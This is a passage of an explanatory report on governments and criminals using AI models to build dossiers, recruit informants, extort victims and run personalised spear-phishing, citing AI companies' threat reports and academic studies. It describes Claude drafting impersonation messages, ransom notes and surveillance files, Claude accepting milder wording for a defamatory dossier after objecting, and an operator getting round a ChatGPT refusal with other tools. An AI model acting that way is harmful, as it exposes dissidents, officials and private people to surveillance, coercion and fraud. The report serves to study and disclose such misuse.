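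A customer would need to check many findings to learn how reliable the confidence ratings are. If 18 out of 20 findings with high ratings proved correct, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If 180 out of 200 were correct, the range would narrow to between 85% and 93%. The customer would also need to check each kind of finding separately, because a model can be reliable about where people live but unreliable about their politics. In the tests on ordinary users, confidence ratings were quite informative when models named the author of a text, but misleading when GPT-4o judged personality.

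The amount of text also matters. Peters and Matz had 200 updates from each person, but S2T's batches of 25 seem to have included posts by several people, so some judgements may have been based on only one or two posts.

Political leanings are especially hard to check in Iran, where open opposition is dangerous. Someone who fears arrest may praise the government in public, and a model could correctly label the post as favourable, with high confidence, but still misjudge the author's views. A customer could test the system on users whose true views it had learned by other means, but the test would leave out those who hide their opinions best. The system could therefore pass the test and still fail to identify the people the customer most wanted to find.

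## State dossiers on lawmakers, clergy and UN officials

S2T's pilot sorted social media users into groups. Three other operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report compiled files on named people, including members of the European Parliament, Catholic cardinals and people in the Israeli government. The operators used Claude mostly to research, translate and write. The files seem to have contained much more biographical than psychological information, and Anthropic reported no case of anyone acting on them.

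### European lawmakers and UN experts

Anthropic linked one operation, GTG-84002, to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with high confidence. Its stated mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that began in Egypt in 1928. The operation also tried to blunt criticism of the UAE over the war in Sudan, where the army has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the paramilitaries, and the UAE denies it, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026).

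With Claude's help, one person researched 18 of the European Parliament's 720 members and several prominent journalists, and built detailed personal files on them. The person ran the work through an AI persona called "Deadshot", which pursued the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The group was small enough that a few researchers could have done the same work by hand.

The operator also compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The UN Human Rights Council appoints these independent experts to investigate particular countries or issues. Anthropic calls the files "counter-accountability dossiers", which suggests that the operator wanted to discredit the rapporteurs or prepare to answer their criticism.

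The purpose of the files on lawmakers is less clear. The operator prepared several of the operation's documents for senior UAE officials, who could have used files like these to decide whom to lobby or attack. Anthropic does not specify which sources the operator drew on or what a typical file contained.

The dossiers on rapporteurs were half of an effort to influence the UN. For the other half, the operator wrote testimony for two people to give at the Human Rights Council's 62nd session, and made sure neither speech mentioned the UAE. The council discussed Sudan at that session on 15 June, according to *Sudan* (2026), Human Rights Watch's statement during the debate. The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation so the testimony would seem to come from independent local witnesses. If both halves had worked, the council would have heard friendly witnesses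 while the UAE undermined the council's hostile experts.

In the case study, Anthropic says it could not confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences. But in a list of trends in the same report, it describes ghost-written testimony as "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The case study is the safer source because it is more detailed and more cautious.

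### Cardinals, Taiwanese churches and Tibetan exiles

The users behind the Chinese operation, GTG-14020, produced Chinese-language dossiers on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora across Asia. Anthropic believes the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. One user said they were an information security officer for the state, and the targets closely matched the priorities of the state and party bodies that manage religion.

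Those targets included senior Catholic cardinals in Asia and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. China and the Vatican have long disputed who should appoint Catholic bishops in China, so a cardinal's views on the country matter to Beijing. The users also compiled files on members of Tibetan Buddhist groups, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some targets were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

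The material came from Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo and foreign ones such as LinkedIn, Facebook and X. The users collected birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and social media accounts. They also gathered floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings, which would help someone watch a bishop's church but not judge his character.

Claude translated and summarised this material and arranged it into reports using internal templates. Each template required the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and the target's *zhuashou*, or "grab handles". Anthropic says the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that wins over or pressures groups outside the party, uses this term for exploitable leverage.

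When a dossier must include a section on scandals, a model that finds nothing serious about a clergyman may fill it with a minor dispute or a rumour from a hostile website, and the reader may take this more seriously than it deserves. Anthropic gives no error rate for the dossiers. It also does not describe anyone using a leverage point from them against a target, although the documents appeared to be for state security offices, which could do so.

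### Hundreds of names from Israel and the diaspora

The Iran-linked operation, GTG-30004, came closest to automated profiling of many individuals. Its operator used Claude to build and run a tool that added public information about each person to an existing list of names. The tool profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The targets included Jewish organisations abroad and people inside and outside the Israeli government. The operator also wanted intelligence reports on Americans.

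Anthropic does not report how many of the people profiled worked for the government, which public sources the tool searched or what a finished profile looked like. As with GoLaxy's files on members of Congress, the profiles could be detailed or almost empty.

The intended use is also unknown. In separate sessions, the operator modified a program that steals login credentials and tried to disguise malware. Knowing where someone works and whom they know could help a hacker write a convincing message, but Anthropic does not connect the dossiers to the malware work. The same details could help someone find a target in person.

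### One office in place of many teams

Anthropic's boldest claim about labour, made in a summary of surveillance trends, is that a Chinese religious affairs unit that "once comprised many teams of analysts" had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The news reports Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeated the claim from Anthropic's account, so they are not independent evidence.

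The case study of the Chinese operation describes much smaller savings. In it, one operator ran four streams of work at once and used Claude to do the work of "a team of analysts". It gives no monthly total and does not mention the earlier teams. The two descriptions could both be true if this operator belonged to a larger office, which would be consistent with Anthropic banning a group of accounts.

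The size of the office matters because it limits the working time available for each investigation. If each person works 22 eight-hour days a month, that time is as follows.

| People in the office | 2,000 investigations a month | 5,000 investigations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 53 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 50 | 4.4 hours | 1.8 hours |

One person could barely read that many reports, let alone check them. Either the office has many staff, or an "investigation" is something short, such as an entry in a daily digest, or most reports go out almost unchecked.

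The same report describes an Iranian organisation, with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in one year, or about 530 a month. By this rough comparison, even at 2,000 investigations a month, the Chinese office would be producing nearly four times as much as that whole organisation. It is more likely that the two were counting different things than that their output differed so much. The Chinese total may also include repeated reports on the same people, so it does not show that the office profiled thousands of individuals.

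Anthropic also does not say how much the old teams produced, so the claim has no baseline. An analyst who spent two days on each dossier would finish 11 a month, so producing 2,000 in a month would take about 180 analysts. If the old teams had matched that output at the same quality, the office would have saved a great deal of labor, but if they had written a few hundred careful studies, it would have traded depth for volume. Anthropic could not have watched the earlier teams at work through Claude, so it presumably relied on something a user wrote, and officials sometimes exaggerate how efficient their offices have become.

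A large saving is still plausible, because GPT-4 was much faster than human readers in the Reddit experiment by Staab and colleagues. Dossier writing also involves a lot of translation and summarising, which language models do well. Without them, an office studying clergy across Asia would need people who could read several languages.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude instead of software engineers to design and program a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and a model on the service's own computers can write a dossier on any phone number that users choose. Anthropic says that none of its surveillance cases involved its most powerful models.

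Intelligence services do more than collect information and write reports. Someone still has to decide whether a report is true, and an officer who wants to pressure a cardinal still has to find a way to reach him. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that governments were "automating parts of the job", a more careful description than one office replacing many teams.

### Whether cheaper files change who is targeted

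Klein also told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target. The three operations support his point about targets, since the Iranian operator started with a list of names and the Chinese users followed long-standing state priorities.

The UAE's alleged interest in European politicians also predates the Claude operation. DAWN's *The UAE's Internationalist Authoritarianism* describes a campaign that the French news site Mediapart revealed in 2023. Emirati intelligence had allegedly targeted prominent European Muslim politicians, journalists and activists, reportedly with the help of a Swiss private intelligence firm, Alp Services. If both accounts are right, the UAE once paid a firm for this kind of work and later had one person do similar work with a chatbot, though it may have continued to hire firms too.

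Profiling that takes less work can bring in new people even if the kinds of target stay the same. A security service that wants to watch a church may stop at the bishops if each file takes two days, but continue to parish priests and their assistants if each takes a few minutes. In its section on cyberattacks, Anthropic argues that lower costs make "previously marginal targets viable".

The college instructor in the Chinese files may be an example, although Chinese security services were watching obscure Falun Gong practitioners long before language models. Klein is probably right about which groups attract attention. But a junior official in one of those groups used to be protected partly because nobody had time to write the file, and that protection is weakening.

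### Dossiers more than psychological profiles

Anthropic says that the operators "profiled" their targets, but most of what it describes is dossier material that an analyst can look up, such as birth dates, contacts and past scandals. None of the three case studies mentions personality traits or any attempt to predict how a person would respond to a particular approach.

The "grab handles" in the Chinese templates are the closest these dossiers come to psychology, but even they could be plain facts, such as a debt or a relative living in China. In Chinese official language, the original term, *zhuashou*, can also mean any practical starting point for a task, so some entries may have been as harmless as a shared acquaintance. The templates have a separate heading for scandals, which makes the harmless reading a little more likely.

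Whether someone would give in to pressure over a leverage point is a psychological question. One cardinal might cooperate to keep an embarrassing investment quiet, while another might report the threat and resign. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the templates covered this question. If little would be lost by failing, an officer could still use the file by approaching the person and seeing what happened.

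The Chinese reports may also have been poor at explaining how their subjects thought. The users told Claude to write from China's point of view, which meant calling the Tibetan administration in exile illegal and separatist and Falun Gong an "evil cult". This language would suit a report for superiors, and facts such as birth dates could still be right. But a reader who wanted to know what a Tibetan leader believed or might accept in a negotiation would have to discount the language. Analysts using George's operational code, by contrast, were meant to reconstruct politics as the leader saw it.

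Two other operations in the same report came closer to psychological profiling. They targeted Uyghurs in Syria and people inside Iran, and looked for things like disillusionment and money trouble. Both drew on large collections of chat messages, whereas the dossiers on cardinals relied heavily on public material. Operators may find it easier to write about someone's state of mind when they can read the person's conversations.

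The weak results on personality offer officials little reassurance, because a model that misjudges someone's character can still find their birthplace, employer and old lawsuits. Mistaken identity is a more serious source of error in these files than misjudged character, especially when a name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. If an office produced 2,000 dossiers a month and 1% of them confused the target with someone else, 20 people a month could be wrongly linked to another person's scandal.

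### A dossier can be false and still useful

A Malaysian case, GTG-84005, shows that an inaccurate dossier can still cause harm. Anthropic linked the case to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to an election-manipulation platform. The operators used Claude to build the platform, which combined about a thousand fake X accounts with a fake news site and census and voter data for all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies.

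The operators also produced dossiers that looked like intelligence reports and contained invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude researched allegations the operators had made against named people, it found no supporting evidence. Claude objected to one dossier as political defamation, and the operators negotiated milder wording.

Whether accuracy matters depends on who will read the file. An officer preparing to recruit or negotiate with someone needs the file to be accurate, because a false one would make the attempt fail. A smear only has to persuade voters or journalists, and the format of an intelligence report, with its headings and codenames, can make an invention look well researched. A language model reproduces that format as easily for false claims as for true ones.

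The UAE's dossiers on UN rapporteurs could have been used to brief officials or circulated to damage the rapporteurs' reputations. Mistakes would have made them less useful as briefings, but might not have mattered much if the operator meant to discredit the rapporteurs. Anthropic does not say whether the dossiers' contents were true.

There is no sign that the Malaysian dossiers convinced many people. Anthropic saw no evidence that the platform's material had spread into real communities. The operators' dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures, and the platform was designed to inflate such numbers. The operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

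### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these operations comes from Anthropic, whose model, Claude, the operators used. Anthropic could see what they typed and what Claude wrote, which is better evidence of intent than marketing material. It could not see what happened to a dossier after someone copied it into an email or printed it, or any work the operators did by hand or with other companies' models.

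Anthropic published only summaries of the files, so outsiders cannot judge how good they were. It chose the cases because they were notable and new, and they therefore do not show how common such profiling is. Other cases in the report had some outside support. For example, researchers at All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. For the UAE operation, Anthropic cites only its own investigation.

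Outsiders can check some of the UAE operation's public activity. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region. Jones's *Amjad Taha, Muslim Brotherhood Maxxing and the Emirati Dysinfluencer Factory* describes a group of influencers and pseudo-news sites that praise the UAE and constantly discuss the Brotherhood and Sudan. Middle East Eye's *Rise of Emirati dis-influencers* says it is unclear who pays for this activity. Nobody has shown that this group and the UAE operation are the same network, and neither article is evidence about the files on lawmakers.

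Anthropic's commercial interests could influence its account in either direction. The company benefits from a reputation for catching misuse, and dramatic cases advertise what its models can do. But Biddle (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, three months before the threat report, that Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and richest emirate, owns part of Anthropic. It is awkward for a company to accuse an investor's government of running a covert operation, which makes the accusation somewhat more credible.

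China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and opposed distortions of fact and smears against the country, according to Baptista and Vicens (2026), in *Factbox-How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*. Its reply was general and did not address the files on clergy. Days before Anthropic's report came out, the UAE had rejected a UN report on its alleged role in Sudan's war, according to Ata (2026), in *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*. That denial concerned weapons and sanctions, not the dossiers on the UN's experts.

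## Profiles used to recruit, intimidate and extort

Anthropic reported no case of anyone acting on the dossiers about lawmakers, clergy and UN officials. In other operations, people offered money to possible informants, talked to targets under a real activist's name, published dissidents' personal details and demanded ransoms. Most of the targets were not officials, and the pressure on them relied much more on private data or police power than on insight into their character.

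### Recruiting informants in Syria

The clearest example of a profile leading to an approach is an operation that Anthropic calls GTG-14010. The operator worked in Chinese and followed the priorities of Chinese state security. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor, not a state officer. The operation targeted Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, who had recently joined the new Syrian army. The Chinese government regards their units as terrorist groups.

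The operator copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Much of this material was probably not public, since members of a WhatsApp group usually expect only each other to read it. Anthropic does not explain how the operator got into the groups. Claude then matched accounts across platforms, mapped who knew whom and wrote profiles in Chinese. The profiles identified people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or ideological disillusionment.

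The operator also singled out people with relatives still living in Xinjiang. Only China's domestic security services can easily reach these relatives, so the information was of little use to an ordinary criminal but gave serious leverage to a contractor who could pass it to those services.

The operator then approached people in Syria who might have access to the Uyghur units and offered to pay them for reports. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and gave advice during conversations that lasted several days. Claude also rated how approachable each candidate seemed. Anthropic suspects that the operator meant to hand the results to a case officer, an intelligence officer who manages informants.

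Anthropic does not report that anyone accepted the money, or that anyone threatened a relative in Xinjiang. It is also unclear how closely the approaches followed the profiles. The operator wrote in Syrian Arabic to people with access to the units, so some recipients may have been Syrians who knew the fighters and had no family in China.

Long before language models existed, intelligence services looked for people who were in debt, separated from their families or had lost faith. The model mainly supplied labour and language skills. The same operator also used it to locate Uyghur businesses in Syria and to plan a campaign against journalists at the Uyghur Post, a diaspora news outlet. The plan included flooding platforms with complaints about the journalists.

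### Talking to targets in an activist's name

The next operation, GTG-84006, obtained some of its material by getting people to talk. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group better known as the MEK. At least four of the people running the operation worked for media outlets of the MEK's political front. Anthropic thinks the MEK's leadership probably directed the work but could not confirm this.

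The operators copied the personal Telegram account of a real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels, which seem to have been largely open to anyone who joined, and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They also analysed about 51,944 archived messages from the private conversations, which they had obtained by deception, and built "psychographic" dossiers on dozens of people, covering their attitudes and values as well as facts about them.

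Conversations like these probably reveal character better than public posts do, as chatbot interviews did in the experiments on ordinary people. If the dossiers covered 50 people, the operators had about 1,000 messages per person, counting both sides. People may also be franker with a friend than with a researcher. But Anthropic does not say how accurate the dossiers were, or which traits or beliefs they described.

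The operators apparently wanted to persuade and recruit people rather than threaten them. Anthropic thinks they sorted their targets to tailor messages. They once sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of the activist's contacts at once. There is no report of anyone joining the group as a result.

The files could still put people in danger. Iran treats the MEK as a terrorist organisation, and the activist's contacts had unknowingly exchanged political messages with it. If Iranian security services obtained a file that combined someone's city, arrest history and private opinions, they could use it to find and detain that person.

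Supporters of the group have objected to the attention this case received. In *Responsible Statecraft’s selective attack on Iran’s opposition conceals Tehran’s AI operations*, Aslani (2026) complained that such allegations overshadow the Iranian government's actions. But Anthropic had described several Iranian state operations alongside this one.

### "Cyber special operations"

Chinese police have used much harsher methods, according to evidence in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. This person had used ChatGPT to edit regular reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad.

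One report claimed that 300 operators worked on these operations in a single province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user listed more than 100 tactics, including some aimed at dissidents' families and mental health.

The teams used AI for profiling, as well as for monitoring, translation and writing. They seem to have relied mostly on open-weight models running on their own computers, so outside companies can see little of this work. OpenAI does not describe what a profile contained. Most of the tactics in the reports required facts about a person, such as a home town or an employer, but no understanding of the person's character.

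The teams claimed to have set up a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. They also spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to make people believe that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. They also forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media company to remove an account, but did not complete the attempt.

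Inside China, the police could add physical pressure. The user described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online, presenting the posters as other people's work.

OpenAI found the website and the false death notices online, and both closely matched the user's account. It could not check the offline incidents, but the user's claims are more believable because US prosecutors accused Chinese police officers in 2023 of a similar campaign that included publishing a dissident's personal details. OpenAI does not say where the teams got their information on dissidents. Some of it was public, such as social media accounts, but a police force can also consult its own records.

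The user wrote that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. A unit has a reason to exaggerate such successes to its superiors. Three accounts that the teams had attacked were still active on X at the end of November 2025, though X had restricted one of them, which belonged to a critic named Hui Bo. The restriction fits the user's claim that operators had provoked Hui into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies.

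Their public posts reached few people. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. This is good evidence that the posts did little to change public opinion, but it is a poor measure of intimidation, because someone who finds their address on a hostile website may be frightened even if nobody else visits it.

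### The failed smear of Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. ChatGPT refused. By the end of October, the user was asking it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the teams had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

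The operators planned to spread negative comments about Takaichi, criticise her position on immigration, blame her for the cost of living, link her to the far right, stir up anger over American tariffs and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. These were ordinary political attacks. As OpenAI describes it, the plan did not rely on Takaichi's temperament or on a secret she might have wanted to protect.

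OpenAI traced the campaign's hashtags to several platforms and found almost no audience. The most popular of its YouTube videos had four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108. Posts on X typically received no response. Some evidence had probably disappeared, since the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

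Takaichi later won an election by a landslide, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. The smear campaign had so few viewers that it could hardly have made a difference, though her victory alone would not prove that it had no effect.

### Extortion with stolen records

Criminals have put pressure on victims more directly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude to break into computer networks and copy data. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, health providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole all of the important data, including medical records, bank details and government login credentials, and used public sources and internet scans mainly to find victims.

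The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware usually does. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and wrote a separate ransom note for each. The notes included exact financial figures, staff numbers and the regulations that a leak might violate. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of two to three days. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

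Anthropic calls these demands "psychologically targeted", but the details it gives concern money, contracts and regulators. An extortionist could use them to frighten a hospital's managers without knowing anything about their personalities.

The criminal also considered extorting individuals whose records were in the stolen files. Anthropic's reconstructed example, made to illustrate the case, includes a plan to threaten an organisation's largest donors with exposure of their gifts. There is no report that the criminal carried out this part, but it would have taken little extra work because the files already contained the names, amounts and contact details.

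Another criminal in the same report built something more like a behavioural profile. They used Claude to analyse browser records that malware had stolen, and ranked each victim's interests by how often the victim visited different sites. Such a profile shows private behaviour that a politician's speeches rarely reveal.

Extortion of this kind continued in 2026, when Anthropic disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it secret. The suspects took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and put stolen material on a public website to increase the pressure. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) lists JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out alone.

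Most of these attacks targeted organisations. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could find material for blackmailing individuals. The researchers used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company whose emails had become public in the early 2000s. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people the employee wrote to. The model correctly identified one married man who was having an affair with a colleague.

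To detect the affair, the model had to connect separate messages in which the man discussed groceries with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another. Analysing all the emails cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee, and Carlini and colleagues expected the price to fall. The experiment used private correspondence, so it shows what an attacker could do after breaking into an official's account, but not that the same secrets can be found in the public record.

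### Why a coercer may accept many mistakes

Suppose someone uses a model to screen 2,000 people, of whom 100 would give in if approached. The model catches 70% of those 100 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 1,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly susceptible | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not susceptible | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| Total | 450 | 1,550 | 2,000 |

Of the 450 people the model has flagged, 380 are false leads. The screen catches most susceptible people, but only about one in six of those it flags is susceptible. This is because people who would refuse outnumber those who would give in by 19 to 1.

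The screen still saves the coercer a lot of work. Approaching everyone would take 20 approaches per success, while approaching only the flagged people would take between six and seven. The coercer would miss 30 possible successes but avoid 1,550 approaches.

These invented error rates are generous. Suppose susceptibility were a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the 100 susceptible people were those who scored highest on it, and a model's estimates correlated at 0.3 with people's true scores, about the level in the personality studies. If the coercer approached the 450 people with the highest estimates, about 44 of them would be susceptible, or roughly one in ten, which is still twice the rate from choosing at random.

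Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a model to search a million random images from the web. It flagged 210 as containing sensitive financial information, but only 12 did. They argue that mistakes matter little to this kind of attacker. If 10% of attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

Building the profiles is also cheap. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that starts with little more than a name and an employer and gathers public information about the person. Each profile took less than 10 minutes and cost less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were accurate. At that price, 2,000 profiles would cost at most $6,000, or about $86 for each of the 70 susceptible people in the example. However, the study measured the accuracy of facts, and nobody has shown that such a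 system can identify who would give in to pressure.

This reasoning holds only if failure does the coercer little harm. Suppose each failed approach has a 1% chance of leading to a public scandal. With 380 failures, the chance of at least one scandal is about 98%. If the risk per failure is 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 4%. A criminal who writes from a disposable account may accept those odds, but an intelligence officer working under diplomatic cover probably won't. Officials are also more likely than most people to have a security office where they can report an approach.

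The coercer's calculation leaves out the harm to the 380 people who were false leads. A civil servant who receives an offer from a foreign service may have to explain it to investigators, and could lose access to secret work while they decide whether to believe the explanation. Someone in an authoritarian state could be arrested just for receiving the message. A false label can also stay in a file after the approach fails, and the next reader may not know that the person refused.

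The harm is greater when the coercer is the target's own government. In a separate Chinese case, Anthropic found that a police academy student had used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Such control could mean stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews or closely monitoring their movements. Anthropic does not say whether the police acted on the list. If they did, anyone named by mistake would have suffered the same treatment as the rest.

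### What the coercer has to threaten

Coercion requires the target to believe the threat and to expect that giving in will prevent the harm. A profile can suggest what someone fears losing, but it does not give the coercer the power to take it away. The extortionist in 2025 could publish stolen records, and Chinese police can visit a dissident's parents. A stranger who has only learned from an official's speeches that the official is anxious has no comparable power. A good profile might help a coercer who has such power predict who would give in, but none of the cases shows a model doing this well.

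Some threats are bluffs. The operators who posed as American immigration officials had no authority over the dissident they warned, but their threat could work if the dissident believed them. Language models and image generators make false documents easier to produce, so a coercer who finds no real leverage may be able to invent some. Offers of money, like those in Syria, and deceptive consulting offers to officials do not need a threat.

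None of the cases reviewed here shows a serving official being coerced with an AI-made profile. Takaichi was in office for most of the campaign against her, but the people running it attacked her reputation and made no demand. The 2025 extortionist stole from government bodies and demanded money from organisations, not from individual officials.

A profile can also harm someone's career without any threat. Anthropic found that two Iranian security units kept files on people in a shared system. The system recorded people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts, and it had an "action" tab. The units also vetted candidates for official positions. Anthropic does not say whether they used the files for this, but if they did, a rejected candidate might never learn what their file contained.

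The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that coercion has not happened, because an official who gave in to blackmail would have strong reasons to hide it, and so would the blackmailer.

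## Spear-phishing built on automated profiles

A spear-phishing email is a deceptive message written for one particular recipient, who only has to believe it long enough to click a link or type a password. Unlike a blackmailer, the sender doesn't need anything to threaten the person with. Researchers have tested this use of language models more thoroughly than coercion, because they can send people a harmless link and count the clicks. Their trials show that a model can research someone and write to them for a few cents. So far, the useful part of a profile seems to be plain facts about the person's work, and there is little evidence that describing their character helps.

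### The 2024 experiment

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for a person, wrote a profile and emailed that person without human help. They recruited 101 people, mainly at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

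| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but not enough about them, and in 4% it described the wrong person. The participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find. Officials are probably no harder to find, since their employers and job titles are usually public.

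The tie between AI and human experts is less informative than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. Also, the AI emails were personalized, while the experts sent their whole group the same invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project, which suited almost any student or researcher.

Personal details did make a difference to some recipients. When asked why they had trusted the emails, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups mentioned personalisation, compared with about 20% in the experts' group and none in the spam group.

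Doing the same research and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per person, while the tool cost about four cents per email. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. But they counted half an hour of the experts' time for every recipient, although the experts used a single email for the whole group. Divided among 25 people, that half hour is 1.2 minutes each, close to the one minute the researchers allowed for the AI. On their middle assumptions, the experts would then make about $52 an hour more than in an ordinary American job, compared with $66 for the AI.

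Automation has a bigger advantage with large, varied groups, because no single email would suit everyone. But the estimates depend on how many clicks lead to money, and the researchers took those rates (0.6% to 7.9%) from ordinary online marketing. Depending on the rate, a criminal would need between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to recover the cost of building the tool. This calculation doesn't apply to an intelligence service that wants one minister's password.

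Heiding, Lermen and colleagues later published the same figures in a journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), so the newer date does not mean they tested newer models.

### Larger trials

In 2025 Heiding helped Reuters test AI-written scam emails on 108 older Americans who had volunteered for a study of emails. About 11% clicked (Reuters, 2025). Reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen written by chatbots, and nobody had profiled the recipients. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on an offer of discounts he said he didn't really need. The test shows that generic AI emails can fool people, but it had no comparison group to show whether they do so better than emails written by humans.

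The largest test of personalised emails took place at a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's security training. They searched for the employees' email addresses and found public information about roughly half of them. Small open-weight models then turned the search results into profiles and wrote most of these people an individual email, typically about a conference, a seminar or a research collaboration. Each email cost about three cents.

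The personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with about 4% for two generic emails. Czybik and colleagues describe this as almost three times the rate. However, most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked less often. A fairer comparison uses the about 550 people who had public information but received a generic email. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails, with the two generic emails combined.

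| Public information about the recipient | Personalised email | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 5.9% |

In this comparison, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, but it made almost no difference for the people with the most information online. This suggests that a senior official's long public record may be of little help to an attacker who wants to personalise a phishing message.

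Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. With more material, the models paraphrased more and used fewer concrete facts, which made the emails vaguer. The measured differences in wording were small, though, and may not explain the whole drop. Prominent people might also be warier of unexpected invitations, but they were only slightly less likely than others to click on the generic emails.

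A researcher with phishing expertise also wrote emails by hand to 100 employees, using the same kind of public information and spending seven minutes on each. Of the 99 who received them, 24 clicked. Even allowing for the small sample, this is well above the models' rate. The models had enough information to write better emails, so a newer model might do better with the same information. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

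The two main experiments therefore gave different results on whether AI matches human experts. Heiding and colleagues used stronger commercial models, and their experts wrote one email for everybody. The German staff also knew that test emails were coming, which probably lowered all the rates. Neither experiment involved politicians. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration by Julian Hazell, who used a model to write phishing emails for more than 600 members of the British Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. He did not send them.

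### Why relevant details work

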